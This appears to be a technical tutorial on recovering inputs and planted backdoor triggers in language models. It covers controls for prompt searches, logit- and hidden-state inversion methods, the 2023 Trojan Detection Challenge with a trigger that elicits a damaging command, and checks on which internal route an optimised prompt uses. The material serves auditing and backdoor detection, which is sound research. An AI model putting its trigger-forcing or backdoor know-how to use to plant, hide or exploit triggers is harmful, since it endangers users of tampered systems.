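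| Control | If the score is high | If the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | The search is supplying answers. Drop every country that this run gets right. | Mild reassurance, since the search may only have failed to steer a random model. |
| Shuffled answers | The model supplied the links between countries and capitals, because the search saw only wrong ones. | The prompt needs correct examples to work. The links may still be stored. |
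| Held-out relation | The tokens draw out facts in general, and the search can't have supplied the currencies. | Inconclusive, because the tokens may suit only the relations used in the search. |
| Random targets | The search can force almost anything, so success on a single capital is no evidence of knowledge. | Forcing has limits, but a capital may be easier to force simply because it is a likelier word. |

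A high score with shuffled answers means different things for different relations. Shuffling doesn't change how often each answer appears, so for continents a prompt could still score well by making the model always answer "Antarctica". This wouldn't work for capitals, because each one is the answer for only one country.

Prompts should be scored only on countries left out of the search, because how well a prompt fits the 15 search countries doesn't show whether the answers were stored in the model or supplied by the search. If a model named one of the 15 capitals at random for each country, about 15 of the $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible prompts would fit all the shuffled country-capital pairs by chance.

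Because one shuffle could be unusually easy or hard, the tester should run that control with 19 different shuffles and use the 19 scores as the controls in Cooper and colleagues' formula. If the prompt found with the correct answers beats all of them, $\hat{p} = 1/20$, which is reasonable evidence that correct examples helped the search find a wording that works on new countries. If the untrained model also scores near zero, the answers for new countries most likely came from what the trained model had stored.

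## Testing whether the recovered tokens are the original input

### How much a one-word answer reveals

An answer such as "Paris" isn't enough to identify the prompt that produced it, because GPT-2 has about $50{,}257^4 \approx 6.4 \times 10^{18}$ times as many five-token prompts as one-token answers.

Measuring the gap in bits makes it easier to compare across cases. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one token out of 50,257 takes $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits, so specifying a random five-token prompt takes about 78. A one-token answer provides at most 15.6 bits on average, which leaves at least 62 bits of the prompt undetermined. The gap is usually larger because models give some answers far more often than others.

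These figures treat every string of tokens as an equally likely prompt. A tester who already knows that the prompt was "The capital of X is", with X one of the 35 final countries, needs only 5.1 more bits of information to identify the prompt, and the answer "Paris" provides all of them. But someone looking for a planted trigger rarely has such a short list of candidates.

Longer outputs carry more information. Skapars and colleagues measured how much this helps on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The inputs were one to three random tokens, and the search saw only the output text. The last column gives the share of wrong inputs among those that reproduced all the text the search had seen.

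| Output tokens seen | Original input recovered | Wrong inputs among apparent successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 48.8% |
| 25 | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 0.0% |

With one output token, almost every apparent success was a different input that gave the same answer, whereas with 50 tokens, every input that reproduced the text was the original. The search still failed to recover five inputs out of six, because it found no input that reproduced the text within its 1,000 steps.

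### Recovering the input from logits

A search that uses the full logits has 50,257 numbers to match at each output position. Suppose the original prompt gave "Paris" a probability of 0.62, "Lyon" 0.05 and "now" 0.03. Many other prompts also make "Paris" the most likely next token, and some may give it 0.95, but a different prompt is very unlikely to reproduce all 50,257 probabilities.

Using this information requires a different score. The usual search makes the target as probable as possible, so it would prefer the prompt that gives "Paris" 0.95 to the original. Skapars and colleagues instead minimise the distance between the candidate's probabilities and the recorded ones:

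$$\Phi_{\text{logit}}(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(p(\cdot \mid x', y_{<i}),\ p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the candidate, $y_{<i}$ is the output before token $i$, and $d$ is a measure of distance. When only the text is available, they use

$$\Phi_{\text{text}}(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[\max_a p(a \mid x', y_{<i}) - p(y_i \mid x', y_{<i})\Big]$$

which is zero for every prompt that produces the text under greedy decoding.

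Their algorithm, SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), can search with either score. Like GBDA, it keeps a table with a row for each input position and a column for each token:

1. Choose the input length and set every entry in the table to zero, so that all tokens start with equal weight.
2. Turn each row into weights that add up to 1, using a low temperature. Feed the model the weighted average of the token embeddings.
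3. Compute $\Phi$ and its gradient with respect to the table.
4. Update the table with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square.
5. Multiply the whole table by a number slightly below 1 (0.98 for GPT-2 small), which pulls every entry back towards zero.
6. Take the top token in each row and run the model on those real tokens. If $\Phi$ is zero up to rounding error, stop and return them.
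7. Every 50 steps, reset Adam's running averages to zero. Every 1,500 steps, also refill the table with small random numbers.
8. Return to step 2 until the search reaches its limit.

The resets help the search leave a dead end. With the settings for TinyStories-33M and a steady gradient, the tenth step after a reset is about three times the normal size, because SODA leaves out Adam's usual correction for shrinking such steps. The full algorithm recovered 79.5% of inputs. Recovery fell to 45.5% with the correction restored, 44.2% without the resets and 20.0% without the pull towards zero.

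That 79.5% comes from 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens on TinyStories-33M. Skapars and colleagues ran the other methods on the same inputs, giving each either the full logits for one output token or 25 tokens of output text:

| Method | Exact matches from logits | Exact matches from text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
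| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Trained inversion model | 3.9% | 0.5% |

PIA is an earlier method that searches over embeddings and then tries token swaps. Given logits, SODA found four times as many exact matches as PIA, but its exact-match rate fell by more than 95% when it had only text. An auditor who can choose what a system records should therefore save logits, even if only a few. Using the five highest logits at each of 25 output positions, SODA recovered 85.7% of inputs that were up to three tokens long.

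The average also hides a steep fall with length:

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 small | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

GPT-2 XL was about as easy to invert as the far smaller GPT-2 small. The Qwen models were harder, probably in part because their vocabulary is three times as large, which allows about 250 times as many five-token prompts. Recovering a five-token prompt, such as "The capital of France is", from GPT-2's logits is a realistic test.

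Ordinary language is easier to recover than random tokens. SODA recovered 95.7% of inputs from children's stories and 87.6% of those from Reddit comments, again for inputs of one to ten tokens. With 100 starting points run in parallel, it recovered some natural inputs of up to 17 tokens, including the 12-token "But I was hoping some people more knowledgeable than myself could help", but these are selected successes. On 5,000 texts of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented personal details, SODA recovered none exactly.

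Whenever SODA found an input that matched the full logits, it was the original, even in tests where the search assumed the wrong length. A failed search is harder to interpret. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so Skapars and colleagues conclude with 90% confidence that if a search fails by then, the original input was not four tokens long. That conclusion depends on how likely the tester thought a four-token input was beforehand. The failure lowers a prior probability of 50% to 9%, but lowers one of 99% only to 91%.

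Skapars and colleagues also recovered the exact text of six triggers planted in a version of Pythia-1.4b, each in under 1,000 steps. Four were strings of unrelated words, such as "older filter then brands external", and two were random characters. But the search used the logits that each trigger produces, and getting those requires running the model on the trigger. An auditor would have them only if the system had saved its logits when an attacker used the trigger.

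### Recovering the input from hidden states

Hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each position in each layer, identify the input more directly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at the last token. "Almost never" has a precise meaning here, which the proof makes clear:

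1. Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, and let $h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $r$ is the last token's hidden state. The prompts collide when $h(\theta) = 0$.
2. The usual parts of a transformer, the design behind these models, make $h$ a real-analytic function, a particularly smooth kind. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a line drawn on paper has no area.
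3. It isn't zero everywhere. For example, some choice of weights makes the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ, and that separates them.
4. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision. Gradient training with ordinary step sizes keeps that probability at zero, because a training step cannot squash a region with volume into a set without any.

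A designer can still build a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between states, so rounding on a computer could make two of them identical. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, and their threshold for a collision was a distance below 0.000001. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found none in Llama 3 or Qwen models, even after rounding the states to 8 bits.

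*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to the model's full output probabilities, with the same caveat about rounding. This would explain why SODA had no false positives when it matched full logits.

Nikolaou and colleagues also gave a recovery method, SipIt, which works because the model's state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The first state depends only on the first token, so a program can try tokens there until one reproduces the recorded state. For "The capital of France is", it finds "The", then tries "The" followed by each possible second token until "capital" matches. Recovering five tokens this way takes at most $5 \times 50{,}257 \approx 250{,}000$ trials, compared with $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ for trying every five-token sequence, and SipIt uses the gradient to choose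 which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 small's states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while PEZ recovered none of the prompts.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower method that reveals more about the errors. At each position, their program adjusts a free vector until the model's last-layer state matches the recorded one. It then runs the model on the real tokens nearest to that vector and keeps the first that reproduces the state. On ten-token prompts from web pages, it recovered 66.9% exactly when checking up to 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5% when checking up to 10,000 with twice as many gradient steps. Most failures were therefore near misses. They were concentrated on common tokens such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others, so in a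 question about a capital, "France" is easier to recover than "of".

Their program can also detect its own mistakes without knowing the original text. When every token is right, the remaining mismatch is close to zero. A wrong token raises it sharply, and by the end of a prompt the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude. SipIt was still better at recovery. On the same 100 prompts, it recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower method's most accurate setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

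None of this helps someone who has only the model's answer. A huge number of hidden states make "Paris" the top token, and the word alone doesn't show which of them produced it. The person can compute hidden states for any candidate prompt but has no recorded states to compare them with. SipIt also needs the states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the last state alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for using it to future work. Trained inversion models don't remove the ambiguity either. The one in *PTP* (2026) can propose several plausible prompts for the same response.

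### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested how well searchers could recover triggers when they had the target outputs but not the logits that the triggers produced. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), the competition aimed to improve methods for detecting hidden functions in language models. The organisers trained Pythia models to give 100 chosen outputs, each in response to ten different triggers. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", and its output was a computer command that could do damage if a program ran it automatically.

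Entrants received the altered model, the original model and all 100 outputs. They also received the triggers for 20 of the outputs, and had to find the other 800 triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. Both use BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share. The forcing score compares the model's output with the target. The recovery score, called recall, takes the ten planted triggers $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ for an output, finds the submitted trigger $s$ most similar to each, and averages the ten similarities:

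$$R = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \max_{s}\, \text{BLEU}(s, t_j)$$

The final recall is the average of $R$ over all the outputs. These are the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Forcing score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, released code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| Universal Adversarial Triggers, a method based on HotFlip | 0.030 | 0.131 |

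Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences resembling the known triggers would have a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because short texts share some words by chance. The winners' recall of 0.167 therefore doesn't mean that they found a sixth of the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the lower estimate and puts the winners' advantage at 0.027, but the higher estimate leaves no advantage. A winning team reports in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) that nobody identified the intended triggers.

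The same team made the model produce all the target outputs on its own machines and 97–98% of them in the official scoring, where a different batch size changed some results through rounding. It had tuned GCG and changed the score to focus on the target's least likely token, since one wrong token makes the whole output wrong. These changes cut the average time per output from 120 seconds to 17 but brought the team no closer to recovering the planted triggers.

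An experiment by Straznickas and colleagues suggests why. They started GCG at the planted triggers, and it kept only about 33% of them, replacing the rest with other strings that made the output more likely. A search that maximises the output's probability would therefore leave the right answer about two times out of three even if it started there, so a better optimiser of the same score would not solve the problem. SODA avoids this when it has the trigger's logits, because the score it minimises is lowest at the original input.

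The organisers' design also made recovery harder because ten triggers led to the same output. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, notes that methods for reconstructing triggers can struggle when several triggers share an output. These methods can still detect tampering. In a 2024 TrojAI round on language models, two teams' methods separated poisoned models from clean ones with a top score of 1.00.

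Recovery has improved since 2023. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports recovering triggers of a few tokens with the access a defender would realistically have. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic computed from the suspect model's weights, without running the model. In two small models, the statistic ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary planted triggers. Training a model specifically to defeat the method could push that token out of first place. Even when the method works, it gives only one token of the trigger, but fixing that token in the prompt would leave a search with one fewer token to find.

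### Checking a candidate trigger

If the tester planted the trigger, the main check is an exact token-by-token comparison. Partial scores need a baseline, as the challenge showed. "The capital of Spain is" matches "The capital of France is" in four of five positions, so it scores 80% despite naming the wrong country. If the original is unknown but someone recorded its full logits, a candidate that reproduces them is almost certainly the original. Without either, the tester can only judge how plausible a candidate is.

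Deleting one token at a time shows which parts of the candidate matter. For token $i$, the loss is

$$\Delta_i = \log p(o \mid x) - \log p(o \mid x_{-i})$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the candidate without that token. Planted phrases often need most of their words. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the trigger "tell me seriously" worked 99.23% of the time on film reviews, but "seriously" alone worked only 20.94% of the time. So if a candidate consists of a real trigger and some filler, $\Delta_i$ should be large for the trigger's words and near zero for the rest.

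Large losses in this check don't prove that the candidate was planted, because a string that merely forces the output may also need all its tokens. If two tokens have the same effect, deleting either one alone may change nothing, so the tester should also delete pairs, of which a five-token candidate has only ten. A token whose deletion causes little loss isn't necessarily filler. For example, deleting "The" from "The capital of France is" may change nothing, although it belongs to the original prompt.

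The tester should next place the candidate at the start, middle and end of unrelated texts and count how often the output appears. The same texts should be run without the candidate, and all the runs should be repeated on the unaltered model if it is available. A candidate that forces the output in both models doesn't depend on the planted behaviour, while one that works only in the altered model probably does, though it may not be the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that altered models also responded to trigger words that nobody had planted, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. In a comment on *discovering backdoor triggers*, Tim Hua says a colleague found prompts that set off a planted behaviour without using the intended trigger.

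Failure in new contexts is also weak evidence if the trainers used the trigger as a complete prompt, as in the challenge, because even the real trigger may stop working inside a longer text. The ten invented capitals in the fifty-country test let a tester measure this in advance:

1. For each invented pair, save the model's full logits after the known prompt, "The capital of X is".
2. Run one search with only the capital's name and another with the logits, leaving all five positions open. Lift the bans on proper nouns, since the original contains one.
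3. Count exact matches for each search. With GPT-2 small, the logit search should recover most of the ten and the name-only search probably none.
4. Apply the deletion and new-context checks to the ten known prompts and to every wrong prompt that still produced the right capital.

If the known prompts and the wrong ones get similar results in the last step, those checks can't pick out an unknown trigger planted in the same way.

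## Checking which internal route the found prompt uses

Two prompts can make a model answer "Paris" through quite different internal steps. Researchers have traced part of the route a model normally takes from a subject to a fact about it, so a tester with white-box access can check whether a found prompt uses the same route.

### From "France" to "Paris"

Besides attention, each layer of the model has a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Attention and the MLP both add their results to the hidden state at each position.

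In "The capital of France is", the model must predict the answer at the last position, but its information about France starts at the token "France". Geva and colleagues tested how information moves between these positions by stopping the last position from attending to chosen tokens, a few layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. Information about which fact is requested therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

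By that point, the model has added a lot of information at the subject's last token. When Geva and colleagues listed the 50 words that best matched the hidden state there, close to half were related to the subject. With the subject's raw embeddings, only 4% were related in GPT-2 XL, and early MLPs accounted for most of the increase. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that in Qwen models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at this position. A tester should therefore trace the route in the model being tested.

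Lv and colleagues traced the capital task through GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers they number from 0. Two attention heads, in layers 9 and 10, attend mostly to the country and copy its name to the last position. A late MLP then shifts the hidden state from the country towards its capital. At the last position, the country's name becomes readable at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. The final layer then lowers the right answer's score. Lv and colleagues saw this drop in every model they tried, so it isn't a sign that a prompt uses an unusual route.

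The two accounts differ on where the model converts "France" into "Paris". Geva and colleagues think the capital is already among the attributes stored at the country's token, and that attention extracts it. Lv and colleagues think attention mostly carries the country's name and a later MLP converts it, although the layer-9 head can do some of the conversion. Both groups agree that attention carries something from the country to the last position fairly late in the model, and the comparison below relies only on this point.

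Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied in *Fact Finding* how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. They narrowed the lookup down to the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 but couldn't work out how those layers do it, and this is still unexplained. They also found that the lookup depends on the athlete's name and not on the text before it. If the same is true of countries, the hidden state at "France" should be similar after three odd tokens and after "The capital of", and most differences between the two prompts should appear at the last position.

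### Swapping Texas for California

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) present a viewer for tracing such routes. It shows a model's hidden states as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The user can read any cell as a list of words, change the cell and rerun the layers above it. Zahedi and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers, on two-step questions such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

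The viewer has two ways of reading a cell. The logit lens scores the hidden state against the vocabulary as if it had come from the last layer. The Jacobian lens first adjusts for the effect of the remaining layers on a hidden state at that depth, averaged over many texts. For US cities, the Jacobian lens typically showed the name of the city's state at the city's token from layer 7, while the logit lens showed it only from layer 22. A tester with only the logit lens could easily miss this intermediate step.

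To find out whether the model uses "Texas", Zahedi and colleagues replaced it with "California" inside the hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_o)\, d_o + s\, |h \cdot d_o|\, d_n$$

Here $d_o$ and $d_n$ are directions of length 1 that stand for the old and new words. The second term removes the old word, and the third adds the new one with strength $s$. With $s = 4$ at the Dallas token in layer 21, the model's answer changed from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%).

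The same edit on other questions gave the new capital in these shares of cases:

| What was swapped, and where | US cities | World cities |
|---|---|---|
| State or country, at the city's token | 92% | 98% |
| City, at the city's token | 65% | 85% |
| State or country, at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

"Texas" is also readable at the last token from layer 23 on. Swapping it there made the model answer "California", a state rather than a capital. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the state at the city's token and doesn't use the copy at the last token.

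The successful swaps are stronger evidence than the failed ones, because a swap can fail when its directions don't match the way the model represents the word at that position. This happened in another experiment, on antonyms, where swapping a word almost never worked but copying its whole hidden state from another prompt worked 80% of the time. The copy at the last token may therefore matter more than the table suggests.

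Copying whole hidden states also shows at which layer the information moves. Copying the city token's hidden state from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer at layer 24 or below, while copying the last token's hidden state worked only from layer 25. On plain country-capital questions, copying the country's hidden state gave the new capital 99% of the time, compared with 73% for the best word swap. Copying is therefore the better choice when two prompts line up token by token.

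### Comparing a found prompt with the ordinary question

In the fifty-country test, found prompts are designed to line up with the ordinary question. Each has three searched tokens, then the country, then one more searched token, so "France" is fourth out of five, as in "The capital of France is". This layout also has the advantage that only the last position can receive information from "France", apart from the position of "France" itself, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

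The comparison goes as follows:

1. **Change the country.** Put "Japan" and then "Australia" in place of "France" in the found prompt. "Tokyo" and "Canberra" suggest that the prompt asks for a capital. "Sydney" suggests that it asks for the best-known city, which would also give "Paris" for France.
2. **Read the last position.** Run the found prompt and the ordinary question, and apply a lens at every layer. Note where the country and the capital first appear among the top five words.
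3. **Block the country.** Stop the last position from attending to "France", first in all layers and then in a few at a time. Record the probability of "Paris" each time.
4. **Copy the country.** Save the hidden states at "Japan" from "The capital of Japan is". Copy them into the found prompt's run at "France", one layer at a time, and note the last layer at which the answer becomes "Tokyo". Do the same with "The capital of France is" for comparison.
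5. **Copy the request.** Take the found prompt's hidden state at the last position, from a layer where the request has arrived but the country hasn't. Copy it into the run on "The currency of Japan is". If the answer changes from the yen to "Tokyo", the found tokens have delivered a request for a capital.

In the ordinary question, blocking "capital" and blocking "France" have their largest effects at different layers, which determines the layers to use in the fifth step. The five steps need only a few dozen short runs per prompt on GPT-2 small.

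| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Paris" survives when "France" is blocked in all layers | The searched tokens supply the answer by themselves. |
| The answer follows the country, and the copy stops working at the same layer as in the ordinary question | The found prompt uses the ordinary route or something close to it. |
| The answer follows the country, but the copy stops working at a different layer | The model may be recalling the fact by another route, or using a looser link between the country and the city. |

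Two control groups make these results easier to interpret. Other ordinary wordings, such as "X's capital is", show how much the route varies between prompts that clearly ask for the capital. These wordings don't line up with the found prompt, so the tester should use them only for the first three steps. Prompts found for false targets, such as "Rome" for the capital of France, show what forcing looks like in the same model, because looking up the capital can't produce that answer. If the prompts found for "Paris" resemble the ones for "Rome" more than they resemble the ordinary wordings, the model probably isn't recalling the capital.

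### What optimised prompts do inside a model

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, made the most direct comparison on factual recall. They tested two open OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on LAMA questions. The prompts were written by people, generated by AutoPrompt, or made of free vectors. For each prompt, they recorded which MLP units became active, then scored the overlap between prompts from 0 to 100. Overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind, but only 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. The machine-made prompts produced more correct answers than the human ones but activated largely different units.

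Some of that difference may come from prompts that don't make the model recall a fact. One prompt AutoPrompt found for the continent relation was "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which may just push the model towards the relation's most common answer. The changed-country test would detect this, but overlap scores can't distinguish it from a second route to stored facts.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied prompts that a search had optimised to give the same continuations as an ordinary prompt. They used 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, plus a small one they trained on children's stories. A simple classifier using only a few values from the last token's hidden state could distinguish the optimised prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy.

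They then set those numbers to zero to test whether optimised prompts depend on them. In most layers, this disrupted ordinary prompts about as much as optimised ones. The numbers are therefore good for detecting optimised prompts, but they don't show that these prompts work by a separate mechanism.

Melamed and colleagues also compared each pair of prompts layer by layer. In chat models, the two started out similar, moved apart in the middle layers and came back together in the last few. The final convergence is unsurprising, since the search had selected prompts with matching outputs. The middle layers are more informative. In a test that asks for a country's capital, they include the layers where information about the country moves to the last position.

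In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied what each token in a prompt contributes. Their main set has 208 ten-token prompts, each of which makes Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation of about eight tokens. They deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the output stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. They could almost never remove the last token, and replacing it nearly always ruined the output.

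Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occurred in Pythia's training text, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the first word of the output was often about as common as pairs in normal writing.

The other tokens that mattered were either fillers or keywords. A filler had to be present, but many unrelated tokens worked equally well in its place. Only a few tokens could replace a keyword, usually ones with related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one garbled prompt that contained "Phoenix", the model's continuation included "making it the largest city in Arizona". When Rakotonirina and colleagues changed "Phoenix" to "Toronto", "Arizona" became "Canada". The model was apparently still using information about the city, even though the text around it was nonsense. But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output, and the replacement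 token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one in only 59% of those cases.

Natural prompts behaved similarly. On average, 61% of their tokens could be deleted without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. Heavy dependence on the last token therefore doesn't show that a prompt is artificial.

The last token is still a weak point in the fifty-country test, because the search chooses it. The search might choose the French word "à", which often comes before "Paris", and the model could then answer "Paris" from that association without looking up a capital. In that case, it would probably still answer "Paris" after at least some changes of country. The tester can also fix the last token as "is" and search only the three tokens before the country, which removes this shortcut but makes the search harder.

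### Many parts behind a simple behaviour

A tester might want to compare the two prompts by listing the attention heads and MLPs that each one uses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Forbidden Facts* how long and untidy such a list can be. They told the open model Llama-2-7b-chat to complete a fact truthfully in one word, but never to say a forbidden word. The model's odds of giving the right answer were more than a thousand times lower when that answer was forbidden than when a wrong one was.

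The model has 1,057 components that write directly to the last position: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLPs and the initial embedding. Wang and colleagues ranked them by how much each helped to suppress the right answer, and needed the top 35 (28 heads and 7 MLPs) to match the full effect. For the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, the numbers were 36 and 34. The heads also worked in different ways. The most important one gave 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another in the top dozen gave it 0.04%. Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain what determines where even one of the heads attends.

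The partial explanation was still enough to predict a failure. One attention head tended to attend to "California" even when another word was forbidden. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" 96.3% of the time. Describing the assistant as "from California" in the instructions reduced this to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

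Suppressing a word is a different task from recalling a capital, which in GPT-2 small relies heavily on two heads. But models can also recall a fact through several sets of layers, so two ordinary prompts may not use exactly the same parts. If a found prompt uses 25 of 35 components, we can't tell from the count alone whether it takes the normal route. Copying a whole hidden state avoids this problem because the state carries the combined result of all the earlier components at that position.

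### Swaps that open an unused route

Swaps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing part of a hidden layer can change the answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. They give a small example with three internal numbers:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output $y$ always equals the input $x$, and the signal travels through $h_3$. The first number, $h_1$, varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second, $h_2$, could affect the output but is always zero.

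Suppose an input of 1 stands for Paris and 5 for Rome. The internal numbers $h$ are then $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. We then replace the part of the Paris run's $h$ that lies along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ with the same part from the Rome run. The two runs differ along this direction because of $h_1$, but the swap spreads the difference equally over $h_1$ and $h_2$. The result is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The answer changes to Rome even though the swap did not change $h_3$, the only number that normally carries the signal.

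In a real model such as GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 internal units that feed into a hidden state of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the possible directions inside it have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL for single directions that would change one fact into another, for example by making the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and found some that worked well. But the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, and copying the MLP's entire activity from a prompt about the Colosseum did almost nothing. The toy example behaves the same way if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the MLP and $h_3$ bypasses it. Copying both of the MLP's numbers from the Rome run gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1.

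These checks are most convincing when researchers already know the ordinary route. Makelov and colleagues also studied sentences that mention Mary and John and then break off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this task to particular attention heads and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where anything above 100% means that it preferred the wrong name on average:

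| What they swapped | Direction inside the layer-8 MLP | Direction in the hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction inside the MLP fails both checks, and the one in the hidden state passes both. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend making swaps in the hidden state, which everything computed so far at that position has to pass through. The California swap in Gemma was made there and worked about as often as copying the city token's whole hidden state, so it is unlikely to be an illusion of this kind.

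The ordinary route shows which components are idle on ordinary questions, but the odd tokens in a found prompt might activate one of them without any swap. Like Makelov and colleagues' search for directions, a prompt search is guided only by the model's output, so nothing steers it towards the normal route. To check a suspicious component, the tester can run the found prompt with no swaps and replace that component's output with its average over many ordinary prompts. If the model stops answering "Paris", and the same replacement doesn't affect its answer to the ordinary question, the found prompt depends on a component that the ordinary question doesn't need.

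## Getting prompts that read as ordinary text

Suppose a search finds that "metro tower fashion France à" makes a model answer "Paris". This shows that a prompt can force the output, but nobody would type this one, so the tester can't tell from it which real questions or documents would have the same effect. With capitals this hardly matters, because the tester already knows the ordinary question. But an auditor who finds five odd tokens that make a model give dangerous advice needs to know whether a customer could trigger the same behaviour by accident, and can't learn that from the tokens.

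Graham and colleagues want fluent prompts because fluent text is more likely to appear in use and harder for a filter to catch. They also assume that it will reveal more about the model's workings and represent a whole family of similar inputs.

Researchers have tried to make prompts read as ordinary text by adding fluency to the score that the search maximises, or by training a second model to write the prompt.

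### Adding fluency to the score

The usual measure of fluency is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt itself. The combined score is

$$L_\lambda(x) = f(x) - \lambda H(x), \qquad H(x) = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $f(x)$ measures how strongly the prompt produces the target. For a one-token target, it can be the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, which is positive when greedy decoding gives the target. $H(x)$ is the prompt's average cross-entropy per token, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts.

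The table scores two candidates with invented values.

| Prompt | Lead of "Paris", $f$ | $H$ | Score at $\lambda = 0$ | at $\lambda = 0.2$ | at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metro tower fashion France à | 5 | 9 | 5 | 3.2 | −4 |
| People arriving in France visit | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | −2 |

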